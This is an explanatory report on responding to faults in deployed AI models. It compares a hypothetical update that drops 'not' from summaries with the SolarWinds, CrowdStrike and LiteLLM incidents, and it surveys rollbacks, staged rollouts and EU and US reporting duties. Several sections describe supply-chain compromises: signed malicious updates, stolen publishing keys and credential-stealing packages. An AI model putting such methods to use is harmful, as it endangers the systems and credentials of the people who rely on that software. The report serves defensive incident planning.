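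SolarWinds sells Orion, which companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. It digitally signs Orion updates so that a customer's computer can confirm that a file came from SolarWinds and that nobody altered it after signing. In 2020, attackers broke into the build system, the machines that turn source code into a finished product. They added malicious code, known as Sunburst, before SolarWinds signed the update, so the signature was valid.

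SecurityWeek reports that SolarWinds found the attackers had not changed its stored source code. A programmer reviewing that code would have seen nothing wrong. Customers received the malicious updates between March and June 2020. The US government attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*.

The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that the malicious code lay dormant for 14 days. A customer that tested an update on a spare machine for a week would therefore have approved it.

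FireEye, a security company that was itself an Orion customer, discovered the compromise while investigating an intrusion into its own network. It disclosed the intrusion on 8 December 2020 and published an analysis of the malicious update on 13 December, about nine months after the update first reached customers. Unlike most customers, FireEye investigated break-ins professionally and had the malicious program on its own machines, where its staff could take it apart.

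A deployer of a hosted model can collect and compare its answers, as Stella Laurenzo did with thousands of Claude Code sessions, but can't inspect the weights or the software around them. A skilled customer may still be the first to notice a fault, but will more often need the provider's help to prove its cause.

#### Exposed customers and harmed customers

SolarWinds wrote to about 33,000 Orion customers on 13 December. It believed fewer than 18,000 had installed an affected version, according to the stock-market filing quoted by Paganini (2020) in *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. After further investigation, the company estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. The US government similarly counted roughly 100 companies and nine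 federal agencies.

By these figures, the attackers broke into fewer than about one in 180 of the customers that had installed the code. The others were exposed but not hacked, though they still had to investigate. Quoting only the 18,000 therefore greatly overstates the number of break-ins. If SolarWinds had warned only the 100, it would have left thousands of other customers with malicious code on their networks, and it could not have known in December which customers had been hacked.

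The same distinction is useful for models, but chance, rather than an attacker, determines which deployers are affected. In the invented case, 4,000 deployers each produce 1,000 summaries a week, and one summary in 500 wrongly omits a "not". After one week, about 13 or 14 percent of the deployers have received no faulty summaries. After four weeks, only about one of the 4,000 has received none. Nearly every exposed deployer therefore has faulty documents, but the number of people harmed depends on who relied on them.

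SolarWinds could reduce its estimate of how many customers were hacked partly because the attack left traces in DNS traffic records, which show the network addresses that computers look up. A faulty AI summary leaves no comparable record of whether a doctor or a claims handler acted on it. The model's provider can count the deployers exposed to the fault but must rely on them to find out who was harmed.

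Signatures have the same limitation for models as for Orion. Abraham and Bucknall found that no provider lets deployers verify that the model they use is exactly the one the provider tested. If providers one day allow this check, it would expose a substitution by a host or reseller, but it would not detect tampering during training, before the provider tested and released the model.

### CrowdStrike: a withdrawal after 78 minutes

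CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that runs partly inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company updated the sensor in two ways. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent out rules for spotting new attack techniques as data files, without staging the release, so that the rules could take effect quickly.

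CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash through four steps:

1. In February 2024, the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. The tests, and the first four rules of this type, had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value.
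3. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific match in field 21. The program that checks rules assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, and approved it.
4. The sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, went past the end of its list in memory, and crashed Windows.

Four successful releases had given CrowdStrike confidence in the fifth, but none of them had used the faulty part.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that it reached 8.5 million Windows devices in those 78 minutes, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines (GeekWire, *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*). Computers that came online later were unaffected.

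Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file did not help machines that had already crashed, because the file was still on their disks. CrowdStrike's sensor loads early when Windows starts, so a machine could crash again before it downloaded the correction. Staff had to start these machines in safe mode, which loads only essential programs, and delete the file. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the usual number of sensors were online, and the shortfall was close to the normal weekly variation.

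#### Staged releases and customers' control over updates

A rollback fixes a hosted model at the next request, but the documents it has already produced need individual repair, as the computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage did. In the invented case, deployers hold 16 million summaries after four weeks, and 32,000 of them are missing a "not" that was in the source. CrowdStrike's customers could see which computers had failed, but these deployers would have to search all 16 million summaries, probably with software that compares each one with its source.

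CrowdStrike now releases its rules in stages and checks for problems before expanding each release. If it had sent the July file to 1 percent of the affected computers first, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and CrowdStrike would have seen them go offline within minutes. Staging would help less with the missing "not". If 1 percent of the 4 million weekly summaries came from the new model, about 80 would be faulty and staff would catch perhaps 20, spread over many companies. A provider would have to check the model's answers during each stage rather than just wait for failures.

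CrowdStrike also let customers choose when and where to install new rules, and gave them release notes. Model providers today resemble CrowdStrike before July 2024. A deployer can pin a snapshot, much as a CrowdStrike customer could stay on an older sensor, but it generally has no say over changes to the safety classifiers or the router. Providers could offer that choice, but a deployer that delayed a new safety classifier would stay open to whatever the classifier would have blocked. CrowdStrike's customers take a similar risk when they delay new rules.

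### Malicious versions of LiteLLM

Attackers have also compromised widely used AI software. LiteLLM is a free Python package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in one format, and some deployers run it as their own gateway. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. They had obtained a publishing key through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its release process, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

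The times below come from that report, company statements and Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* (2026), a compilation of public records. PyPI gives intervals instead of clock times, so the two approximate times are based on the assumption that it counted from the first upload.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers publish version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers publish version 1.82.8 |
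| 11:48 | An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that used the package, posts a public warning on GitHub |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives its first report |
| 12:36 | A discussion starts on the forum Hacker News |
| By 13:03 | Someone using the owner's account has closed the GitHub warning as "not planned" |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| By 16:00 | LiteLLM's team and PyPI have deleted both versions |

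As with SolarWinds, a customer raised the alarm. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) describes how an engineer investigating a frozen laptop used Claude Code to trace the problem to the LiteLLM package. The usual channel for warning other users, the GitHub discussion, soon stopped working because hundreds of bots flooded it, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). FutureSearch concluded that attackers had probably taken over the maintainer's accounts. Deployers therefore need a way to report a compromise without going through the compromised organisation. In this case they could report it to PyPI, which received 13 reports.

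Sources differ on how long the malicious versions were available. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably the best, because PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine.

LiteLLM's notice includes user-written scripts that search a company's build records for the bad versions. By default, the scripts cover only builds up to 12:44, about half an hour before the quarantine by PyPI's timing, so a company that kept the default could miss an infected machine. The notice itself advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check.

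Many victims would not have known that they used LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 other packages on PyPI that depend on it, and 88 percent of them allowed the malicious versions. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the software, were safe because the image specified an exact version of every component.

Anyone who had installed the package was still at risk after it was deleted, because the malicious code collected passwords, cloud credentials and keys for other services and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine. It updated its notice over the following days and released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March.

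LiteLLM was compromised again in October, seven months after the March attack. Attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to publish malicious copies through both PyPI and Docker, according to Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The affected version was 1.107.0, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026). The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces the theft to a leaked key that nobody had revoked. After the March attack, PyPI had recommended that projects require a person to approve each release, but the October attackers used the stolen credentials to approve their own releases.

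In November, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents, within about half an hour, according to *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The versions, which are no longer on PyPI, stole cloud credentials, according to *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026).

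PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations in March fetched the newest version. It recommends pinning every component to a specific version and refusing any release less than, say, three days old. A three-day wait would have protected those users from the March attack, but it would also have delayed the Log4j fix in December 2021, when attackers were scanning for vulnerable systems within hours. PyPI therefore advises pairing the delay with a tool that lets security fixes through immediately. That only works if someone labels the update as a security fix, and only two of the nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

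## Response plans for providers and deployers

A provider that confirms a fault in a model has many options short of shutting it down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts them into five groups and builds a response plan around them. The plan is meant for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen, and for models that the provider still controls. Much of it also suits ordinary faults, but some of its measures would make a fault like the missing "not" worse.

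### Four stages and five groups of corrections

O'Brien and colleagues adapted their four stages from guidance on computer security incidents:

1. **Preparation.** The provider works out what could go wrong, sets triggers for action, decides who may act, and agrees fallbacks with its customers.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff collect test results, user reports and news, and separate real incidents from false alarms.
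3. **Execution.** Staff contain the harm, remove its cause, and alert customers and authorities.
4. **Recovery and follow-up.** Staff test the repair, restore service, and review why nobody caught the fault earlier.

The corrections belong to the third stage. The last column below shows how they apply to the hypothetical case, in which an updated model drops the word "not" from one summary in 500.

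| Group | Examples | Effect on the missing "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block an abusive account, or serve only approved customers | None on the error rate, because no user causes the fault |
| Limits on request rates | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Fewer faulty summaries, but equally fewer correct ones |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs, or shorten the text a model can handle | A filter could catch lost negatives once someone had built it |
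| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications | Protects patients if every clinic complies |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, or cut power to its servers | Stops the errors, along with every product that has no fallback |

O'Brien and colleagues treat reverting to an earlier model as a fallback for customers, to use alongside these restrictions. If an update introduced the fault and the older version is still available, reverting is the obvious first choice.

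Some corrections can start automatically. In one of the paper's scenarios, the provider cuts off most users once they mark more than 3 percent of answers as unsatisfactory. That limit would not catch the missing "not", which affects only 0.2 percent of summaries and which readers usually miss. So a person also needs the authority to start a response. O'Brien and colleagues do not settle who that should be, but they mention the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line. In the scenario with the 3 percent limit, the head of the security team shuts a model down while the chief executive is asleep.

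### What later guidance adds

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* asks providers to set criteria in advance for when to restrict a model to fewer uses, suspend it during repairs, or retire it permanently. Microsoft adds written conditions for entering and leaving each stage of a response, with a named owner for each. It treats lists of blocked inputs as a temporary measure, to be replaced by a proper fix.

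According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a deployer may need to disable an affected application and contact the provider, while the provider may need to isolate servers, revoke access, freeze customers' fine-tuning or return to a saved version known to be safe. The paper draws on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among the field's priorities. It discloses that several authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

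Much of the newer guidance is about security. CISA has worked with companies on a playbook for AI security incidents, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) comes from a project to prepare cybersecurity defenders. The missing "not" failure involves no attacker, so a provider that has only a security playbook might leave reports of it with its support desk.

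### The missing "not", hour by hour

The times and numbers in this illustrative timetable are invented. Four weeks after the Monday update, the model is producing about 48 faulty summaries an hour across its 4,000 deployers. On Tuesday morning the insurer sends the provider test results showing six lost negatives in 3,000 summaries from the new snapshot and none in 3,000 from the old one.

| Time | Provider | Deployers |
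|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9:00 | The on-call response lead connects the insurer's result with reports from the clinic and the law firm, and declares an incident | The insurer has staff check each new summary against its source |
| 9:10 | Engineers freeze updates to the model and stop the automatic deletion of records | All three companies save their documents, summaries and request logs |
| 9:40 | A second test confirms the fault | The clinic and the law firm also start checking new summaries |
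| 9:45 | Staff call hospitals, clinics and pharmacies, then hosts and gateways | The clinic pins the old snapshot |
| 10:00 | The provider publishes a warning and starts moving the alias back to the old snapshot | Deployers that pinned the new snapshot switch to the old one |
| 15:00 | The alias now leads only to the old snapshot | Deployers start searching four weeks of summaries |
| Next seven days | Engineers test the service daily and look for the cause | Deployers correct documents and tell the people who relied on them |
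| Three weeks later | A repaired snapshot passes its tests and enters a staged rollout | Deployers test it before switching |

The response lead declares the incident before anyone knows why the model drops words. Even if the rollback had no effect until 15:00, those six hours would add fewer than 300 faulty summaries, compared with 8,000 from waiting a week to find the cause.

The second test takes only half an hour because the provider uses documents with many negatives. Suppose the model drops each negative with the same probability, and an ordinary document, which contains two, has about a 1 in 500 chance of producing a faulty summary. A document with 20 negatives then has about a 1 in 50 chance, so testing 150 of them gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. The provider would need about 1,500 ordinary documents to have the same chance.

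O'Brien and colleagues recommend contacting safety-critical customers first, then other businesses, then individual subscribers. In this incident, hosts and gateways come second, because the provider may have no other way to reach some of the hospitals. The public warning can follow within minutes, since no attacker could exploit this fault.

The provider keeps both snapshots, the settings of its router and safety classifiers, and a record of every change since the update. It also keeps the faulty snapshot running for a few testers, because nobody could reproduce the errors without it. The text of customers' requests is harder to preserve. Microsoft warns that privacy settings can leave investigators with too little evidence, and advises organisations to resolve the conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident.

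Normal service returns on Tuesday afternoon, but the incident stays open while deployers search for damaged documents. The clinic has produced 2,400 summaries since the update, and about five are faulty. If its checking software catches those five and also wrongly flags 2 percent of the correct summaries, staff have about 53 documents to read. The repaired snapshot has to meet a stricter standard, such as producing 15,000 test summaries without dropping a negative.

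This timetable may be optimistic. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, and a provider that has already reassigned the old snapshot's servers could take longer.

### How a correction can cause harm

O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model could lead to deaths in some industries. Early shutdowns were comparatively easy because few products depended on the systems involved. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days.

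Deployers lost all access to a leading model on Friday 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by disabling both for everyone, according to Fortune (2026). The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to the company statement quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic disabled the models the same day.

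The US export order that shut off Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 affected deployers in different ways. The gateway company Vercel suspended Fable 5 for all its users and did not know whether it would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. New queries reportedly went to older models such as Opus 4.8, while sessions already under way ended in errors (The Executive Brief, *US export order shuts off Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic had restored access worldwide by 1 July, 19 days after the order (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A deployer has to cope with a sudden withdrawal in the same way whether the cause is a legal order, as it was here, or a faulty update.

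A rollback is less disruptive, but it can bring back an older flaw. Suppose the Monday update, which drops a "not" from one in every 500 summaries, also fixed a fault that garbled a dose in one in every 1,000 summaries of medical notes. Rolling back would restore the missing "nots" but bring back the dose errors. The clinic might reasonably reject both versions and have staff write its medication summaries. The law firm, which never summarises doses, should accept the rollback at once. A provider could therefore make the old snapshot the default and let deployers choose another version once they know the risks of each.

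Rollbacks can also break products that deployers have tuned to the new version. A deployer may have shortened its prompts because the new model needed fewer instructions, or started sending documents that are too long for the old one. These failures are easier to notice than a word missing from the model's output.

Providers may hesitate to withdraw a model because they could lose customers to a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could share some of the losses through a mutual insurance fund, like those shipowners use.

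### Allowlists and agreed fallbacks

An allowlist names customers who keep their access when the provider restricts everyone else. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, people misuse a model for political destabilisation and industrial espionage, and the provider limits prompts per hour for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services and energy companies. The argument for an allowlist is that it makes restrictions less harmful, so the provider can act sooner.

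The allowlist requires someone to verify each customer's identity and use, and a provider that sells through hosts may not know which hospitals depend on its model. Attackers may also try to take over approved accounts. In another of the scenarios, the provider rejects an allowlist for this reason and withdraws the model completely.

During a quality fault, an allowlist can harm the customers it is meant to protect. If the provider withdrew the model that drops "not" but left hospitals connected, the hospitals, which have the most to lose, would keep receiving faulty summaries. In the paper's shutdown scenario, about 15 percent of approved customers' requests still get unrelated answers. The provider should still keep a list of safety-critical customers, but during a quality fault it should use the list to decide whom to move off the model first.

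Anthropic used an allowlist to limit its Mythos model to organisations that manage critical infrastructure from April 2026, according to the newsletter aicentral. But being on the allowlist would not have preserved access to Mythos 5 in June, because the company disabled that model for all customers.

O'Brien and colleagues also want contracts to require fallback plans for safety-critical uses, such as switching to an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They suggest exempting exceptional safety measures from service guarantees, so that a provider does not feel pressed to restore a dangerous model. Deployers should read such a clause carefully, because a broad one could also excuse ordinary outages.

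Having staff take over the model's work is expensive. If a person needs ten minutes to write a summary, the clinic's 600 summaries a week would take 100 hours. The clinic could have staff write only the medication and allergy notes and let the other summaries wait. Switching to another model costs less, but that model may make similar errors or depend on the same supplier, and its prompts need regular testing. O'Brien and colleagues add that in some uses, such as decisions about launching nuclear weapons, limiting AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

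### Fixed snapshots or automatic updates

A deployer that pins a model snapshot avoids new faults in the weights but waits longer for fixes, while one that follows an alias for the latest version gets new faults and fixes sooner. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists both insecure updates and the lack of a rollback among the weaknesses of deployed systems, so a deployer needs a response plan with either choice.

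Whether a deployer should wait before updating depends partly on how often updates are faulty. Suppose each update prevents two serious errors per 10,000 summaries, but some updates also introduce the missing "not", which adds 20. Other deployers and the provider take four weeks to find and fix that fault. For every 10,000 summaries in those four weeks, a deployer that waits has two errors it could have prevented, but avoids an average of 20 × p errors, where p is the share of updates with the fault. The two are equal when p is one in ten. If fewer updates are faulty, the deployer has fewer errors on average by updating at once.

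The result depends on how the deployer uses the model. A clinic may consider one missing "not" worse than several clumsy sentences, which lowers the break-even point. A security flaw that attackers are already exploiting makes waiting riskier. The calculation also assumes that someone else adopts the update and reports its faults. If every deployer waited four weeks, many faults would remain when they switched.

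A deployer that can afford extra model fees and staff time can pin its live product to one model snapshot and send copies of some real requests to the newest snapshot. Users don't see the newest snapshot's answers. The deployer switches to it when those answers pass its tests.

### Staged rollout and deployers' own tests

A staged rollout starts with a small share of traffic, and how the provider chooses that share affects what it can learn. If the provider picks 1 percent of requests at random, the 80 or so faulty summaries a week would be spread across 4,000 deployers, and few would see more than one.

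The provider could instead move 40 volunteer deployers entirely to the new version. They would also receive about 80 faulty summaries a week, but they would know about the trial and could compare every summary with its source. Together they would find about 11 lost negatives on the first day. But volunteers may not represent all deployers. If no law firm volunteers, a fault that affects only leases will go unnoticed, so a provider might use volunteers first and random traffic afterwards.

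Deployers can run similar tests with a fixed set of documents whose correct summaries they know. The insurer's set should include long policies, exclusions and sentences with several negatives, where errors would do the most harm. The insurer should run the tests before switching snapshots and at regular intervals afterwards, because parts of the service can change even when the snapshot's name stays the same. It should also add each fault it finds to the set, so that the tests will catch the fault if a later update brings it back.

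### Open-weight models

A provider cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and has no complete list of those people. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from most of their plan because they consider restrictions on them "largely unenforceable". The provider can still publish a warning and a repaired version, but others have to do most of the containment.

Many deployers use open-weight models through hosts, which can do the most in an incident because they know their customers and can replace a faulty version for all of them. In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could also help identify who is running a harmful model, work out which model it derives from, and shut it down. They acknowledge that tracing an incident back to a particular cloud company needs more work.

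A repository that distributes model files can block new downloads of a faulty version and direct visitors to the repaired one. *AI Sandbox* (2026), a technical report on one AI platform, describes similar measures, including quarantine for malicious files and temporary blocks on exporting affected models. These measures do not affect copies that people have already downloaded or exported.

Deployers that run their own copies of a faulty model have to find and replace them. A content hash can show whether a file matches the one named in a warning. Fine-tuning or quantization changes the hash but may not remove the fault, so deployers also need a record of each file's base model. The Coalition for Secure AI has also published guidance on signing model files (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks*, 2025).

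Deployers that run their own copy of an open-weight model can return to the old file without waiting for the provider, if they have kept it, and nobody upstream can switch their copy off. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the French company Mistral argues that open weights let businesses choose how to deploy a model and add the safety controls they need. This benefits companies with the staff to do that work, but a small clinic may have nobody who would see a warning about the model.

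Investigators would also need different evidence of a common cause if the missing "not" arrived in an open-weight release. Deployers would install the release on different days over several months, so their errors would have no shared starting date. Investigators would have to compare file versions instead.

### Evidence from drills and real incidents

There is little evidence that these plans work. O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios are hypothetical, and much of the later guidance recommends exercises without reporting results. Microsoft advises at least one exercise a year with an AI-specific scenario, and *AI Sandbox* schedules two. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from NVIDIA's safety framework that describes regular drills.

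The most direct public information comes from a company survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked whether providers had tested a global rollback within 12 hours and held a live emergency drill in the past year:

- Z.ai, a Chinese company, said that it had done both, but its published answer repeats the survey's wording and does not describe the drill. It had reported the same capabilities to the Future of Life Institute (2025) for an earlier edition.
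- OpenAI said that it can roll models back globally and cited the GPT-4o case, which took longer than the survey's 12 hours. It did not mention a drill.
- Anthropic referred to its policy documents.
- The published table shows no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta.

All of these answers come from the companies themselves. Gekker and colleagues call current response practices "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and want exercises to test playbooks before companies adopt them widely. China's standards committee TC260 has adopted a four-phase emergency system for AI, but *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that much of the technical work remains to be done.

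Real incidents provide somewhat better evidence, but mainly about the provider's response. The GPT-4o rollback and the withdrawal of Fable 5 show that a provider can change or remove a model for everyone within about a day. They do not show how many deployers had a working fallback or whether any found and corrected bad outputs.

An exercise could test how well a response plan works without putting anyone at risk. A provider could plant a known fault in a test version of a model and have volunteer deployers run it on invented documents. Organisers would then record how long the first report took, when the provider linked it to other reports, how many deployers the warning reached, and what share of the faulty documents the deployers found.

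## Laws, contracts and agreements on who must notify whom

In the timetable for the missing "not", the insurer chooses to send its test results to the provider, and the provider chooses to warn 4,000 deployers an hour after declaring an incident. Few laws require either step. Most of the new legal duties require companies to report to governments, and only after serious harm.

### Who counts as a provider in the EU's AI Act

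The EU's AI Act has the most detailed reporting chain, but it uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from how this report has used them so far. Suppose a software firm uses OpenAI's model to build a tool that helps emergency departments decide whom to treat first, and a hospital buys it. Under the Act, the software firm is the provider of an AI system, the hospital is its deployer, and OpenAI is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. In this report's earlier usage, the firm and the hospital are both deployers and only OpenAI is a provider. Below, "product maker" means a company in the software firm's position.

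The Act's main incident rules cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used for emergency triage, hiring and credit scoring. Most products have no duties under the Act. According to the European Commission, the EU estimated while preparing the Act that this would be true of 85 percent of AI systems.

The three companies in the missing-"not" case are probably in the same position. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes courts but not private law firms, and the pricing of life and health insurance but not flood claims. The clinic's tool could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device, but software that only summarises notes may not count as one.

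### From deployer to provider

Under *Article 26* of the EU AI Act, an organisation that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk product must immediately inform the product maker, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the maker does not answer in that time, the organisation takes over the maker's duty to report. If the organisation only has reason to think that normal use creates a risk, it must stop using the product and report the risk without undue delay. It must also keep the product's logs for at least six months where it controls them, which would help it find bad outputs later.

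When the failure is in OpenAI's model, the hospital tells the software firm and the firm tells the authority, but these rules don't require either of them to tell OpenAI. The firm would probably contact OpenAI anyway, because it needs a fix.

Article 25 of the Act requires the maker of a high-risk product and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the maker needs from them. If a company turns somebody else's general-purpose product into a high-risk one, the original supplier must provide the necessary information and reasonable technical access, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly prohibiting that use of its product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added fines for breaching either duty.

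These deployer and supplier duties do not apply yet. The amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Products already on the market on those dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the model behind a product counts as a significant change.

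From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. This could cover a security flaw in an open-weight model built into a product. It would not cover a model that leaves the word "not" out of its output, because no attacker can exploit that error.

Deployers' other reports to providers are voluntary, as are the flaw reports that researchers and users already submit. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for model providers, asks its signatories to tell deployers and users how to report serious incidents. The code cannot require anyone to report, and if the clinic caught one wrong summary, it would have no serious incident to report.

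### From provider to authority

Product makers and model providers have separate duties to report to governments. The European Commission's edition of *Article 73* requires a product maker to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

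The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's draft guidance lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime as possible causes. It also covers indirect harm, such as when a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis based on a faulty analysis of a scan. A drop in accuracy that leads to none of these results is not reportable, however many products it affects.

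The Act's two-day limit also covers a "widespread infringement", which means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries. The draft guidance adds that the event must be a serious incident. An upstream fault would therefore not qualify just because it appeared in 4,000 products.

The Act has separate reporting rules for providers of models with "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models. These providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for its signatories and asks them for updates until they resolve the incident.

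US states have set higher thresholds. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" at companies that develop frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. These include theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves specific dangers, such as help with making weapons, and threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

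New York's RAISE Act adopts some of California's key definitions but shortens the notification deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the law as focused on catastrophic risk.

The main deadlines are:

| Rule | Who reports | First report due | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
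| AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk AI products | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with such models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Voluntary, since 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
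| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists Article 73 of the EU AI Act as in force since 2 August 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the postponement covers only other parts of the Act. But the postponed parts include the rules that decide which products are high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

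#### Where the reports end up

If the missing "not" did cause serious harm in a few high-risk products, each product maker would report to its own national authority, possibly under different laws. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and makers report physical harm under the EU's medical device rules. Banks and energy companies also have their own reporting systems.

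Under the 2026 amendments, a company that develops both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, reports incidents with high-risk uses of the product to the AI Office instead of a national authority. An independent company that builds a product on the same model generally still reports to a national authority.

National authorities must immediately pass every report to the Commission, which could then look for a common cause. The draft guidance says that one purpose of reporting is to reveal harmful patterns early. It mentions an alert system between authorities but gives no details. Such a system would work for upstream failures only if reports named the underlying model, snapshot and host. New York's report form must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to IRMI, an insurance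 publisher. That list omits the model version and the affected customers. Members of the public can also report incidents in New York, so a clinic could in principle alert the state, but not about an ordinary faulty summary.

The Act also requires a product maker investigating a serious incident to inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft guidance lists software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files as examples of such alterations. If the product uses a model alias, this rule protects evidence only weakly unless the provider also keeps the faulty snapshot.

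The EU's duty on model providers is the most likely of these rules to cover the missing "not". If a patient died after a doctor relied on a faulty summary, the provider of a systemic-risk model might have to report the death, even though the product was not high-risk. The provider would first have to learn of the death and connect it to the model. California's law would probably not require a report, because nobody had stolen or lost control of the model and the fault did not create one of the catastrophic risks the law covers.

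Regulators can also ask questions without waiting for a report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### From provider to deployer

The clinic would benefit most from prompt warning of a new fault, which the law covers least. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that, from August 2025, model providers must document their models. They must give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and keep that information up to date. The required contents resemble a product manual and include the model's release date, permitted uses and accepted inputs. A known tendency to drop the word "not" is arguably one of the limits covered, but the Act sets no deadline for telling deployers about a new fault.

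Under the Code of Practice, a product maker can at least ask a signatory for necessary information, and the signatory should normally answer within 14 days. In the missing-"not" case, the model could produce another 16,000 faulty summaries in that time.

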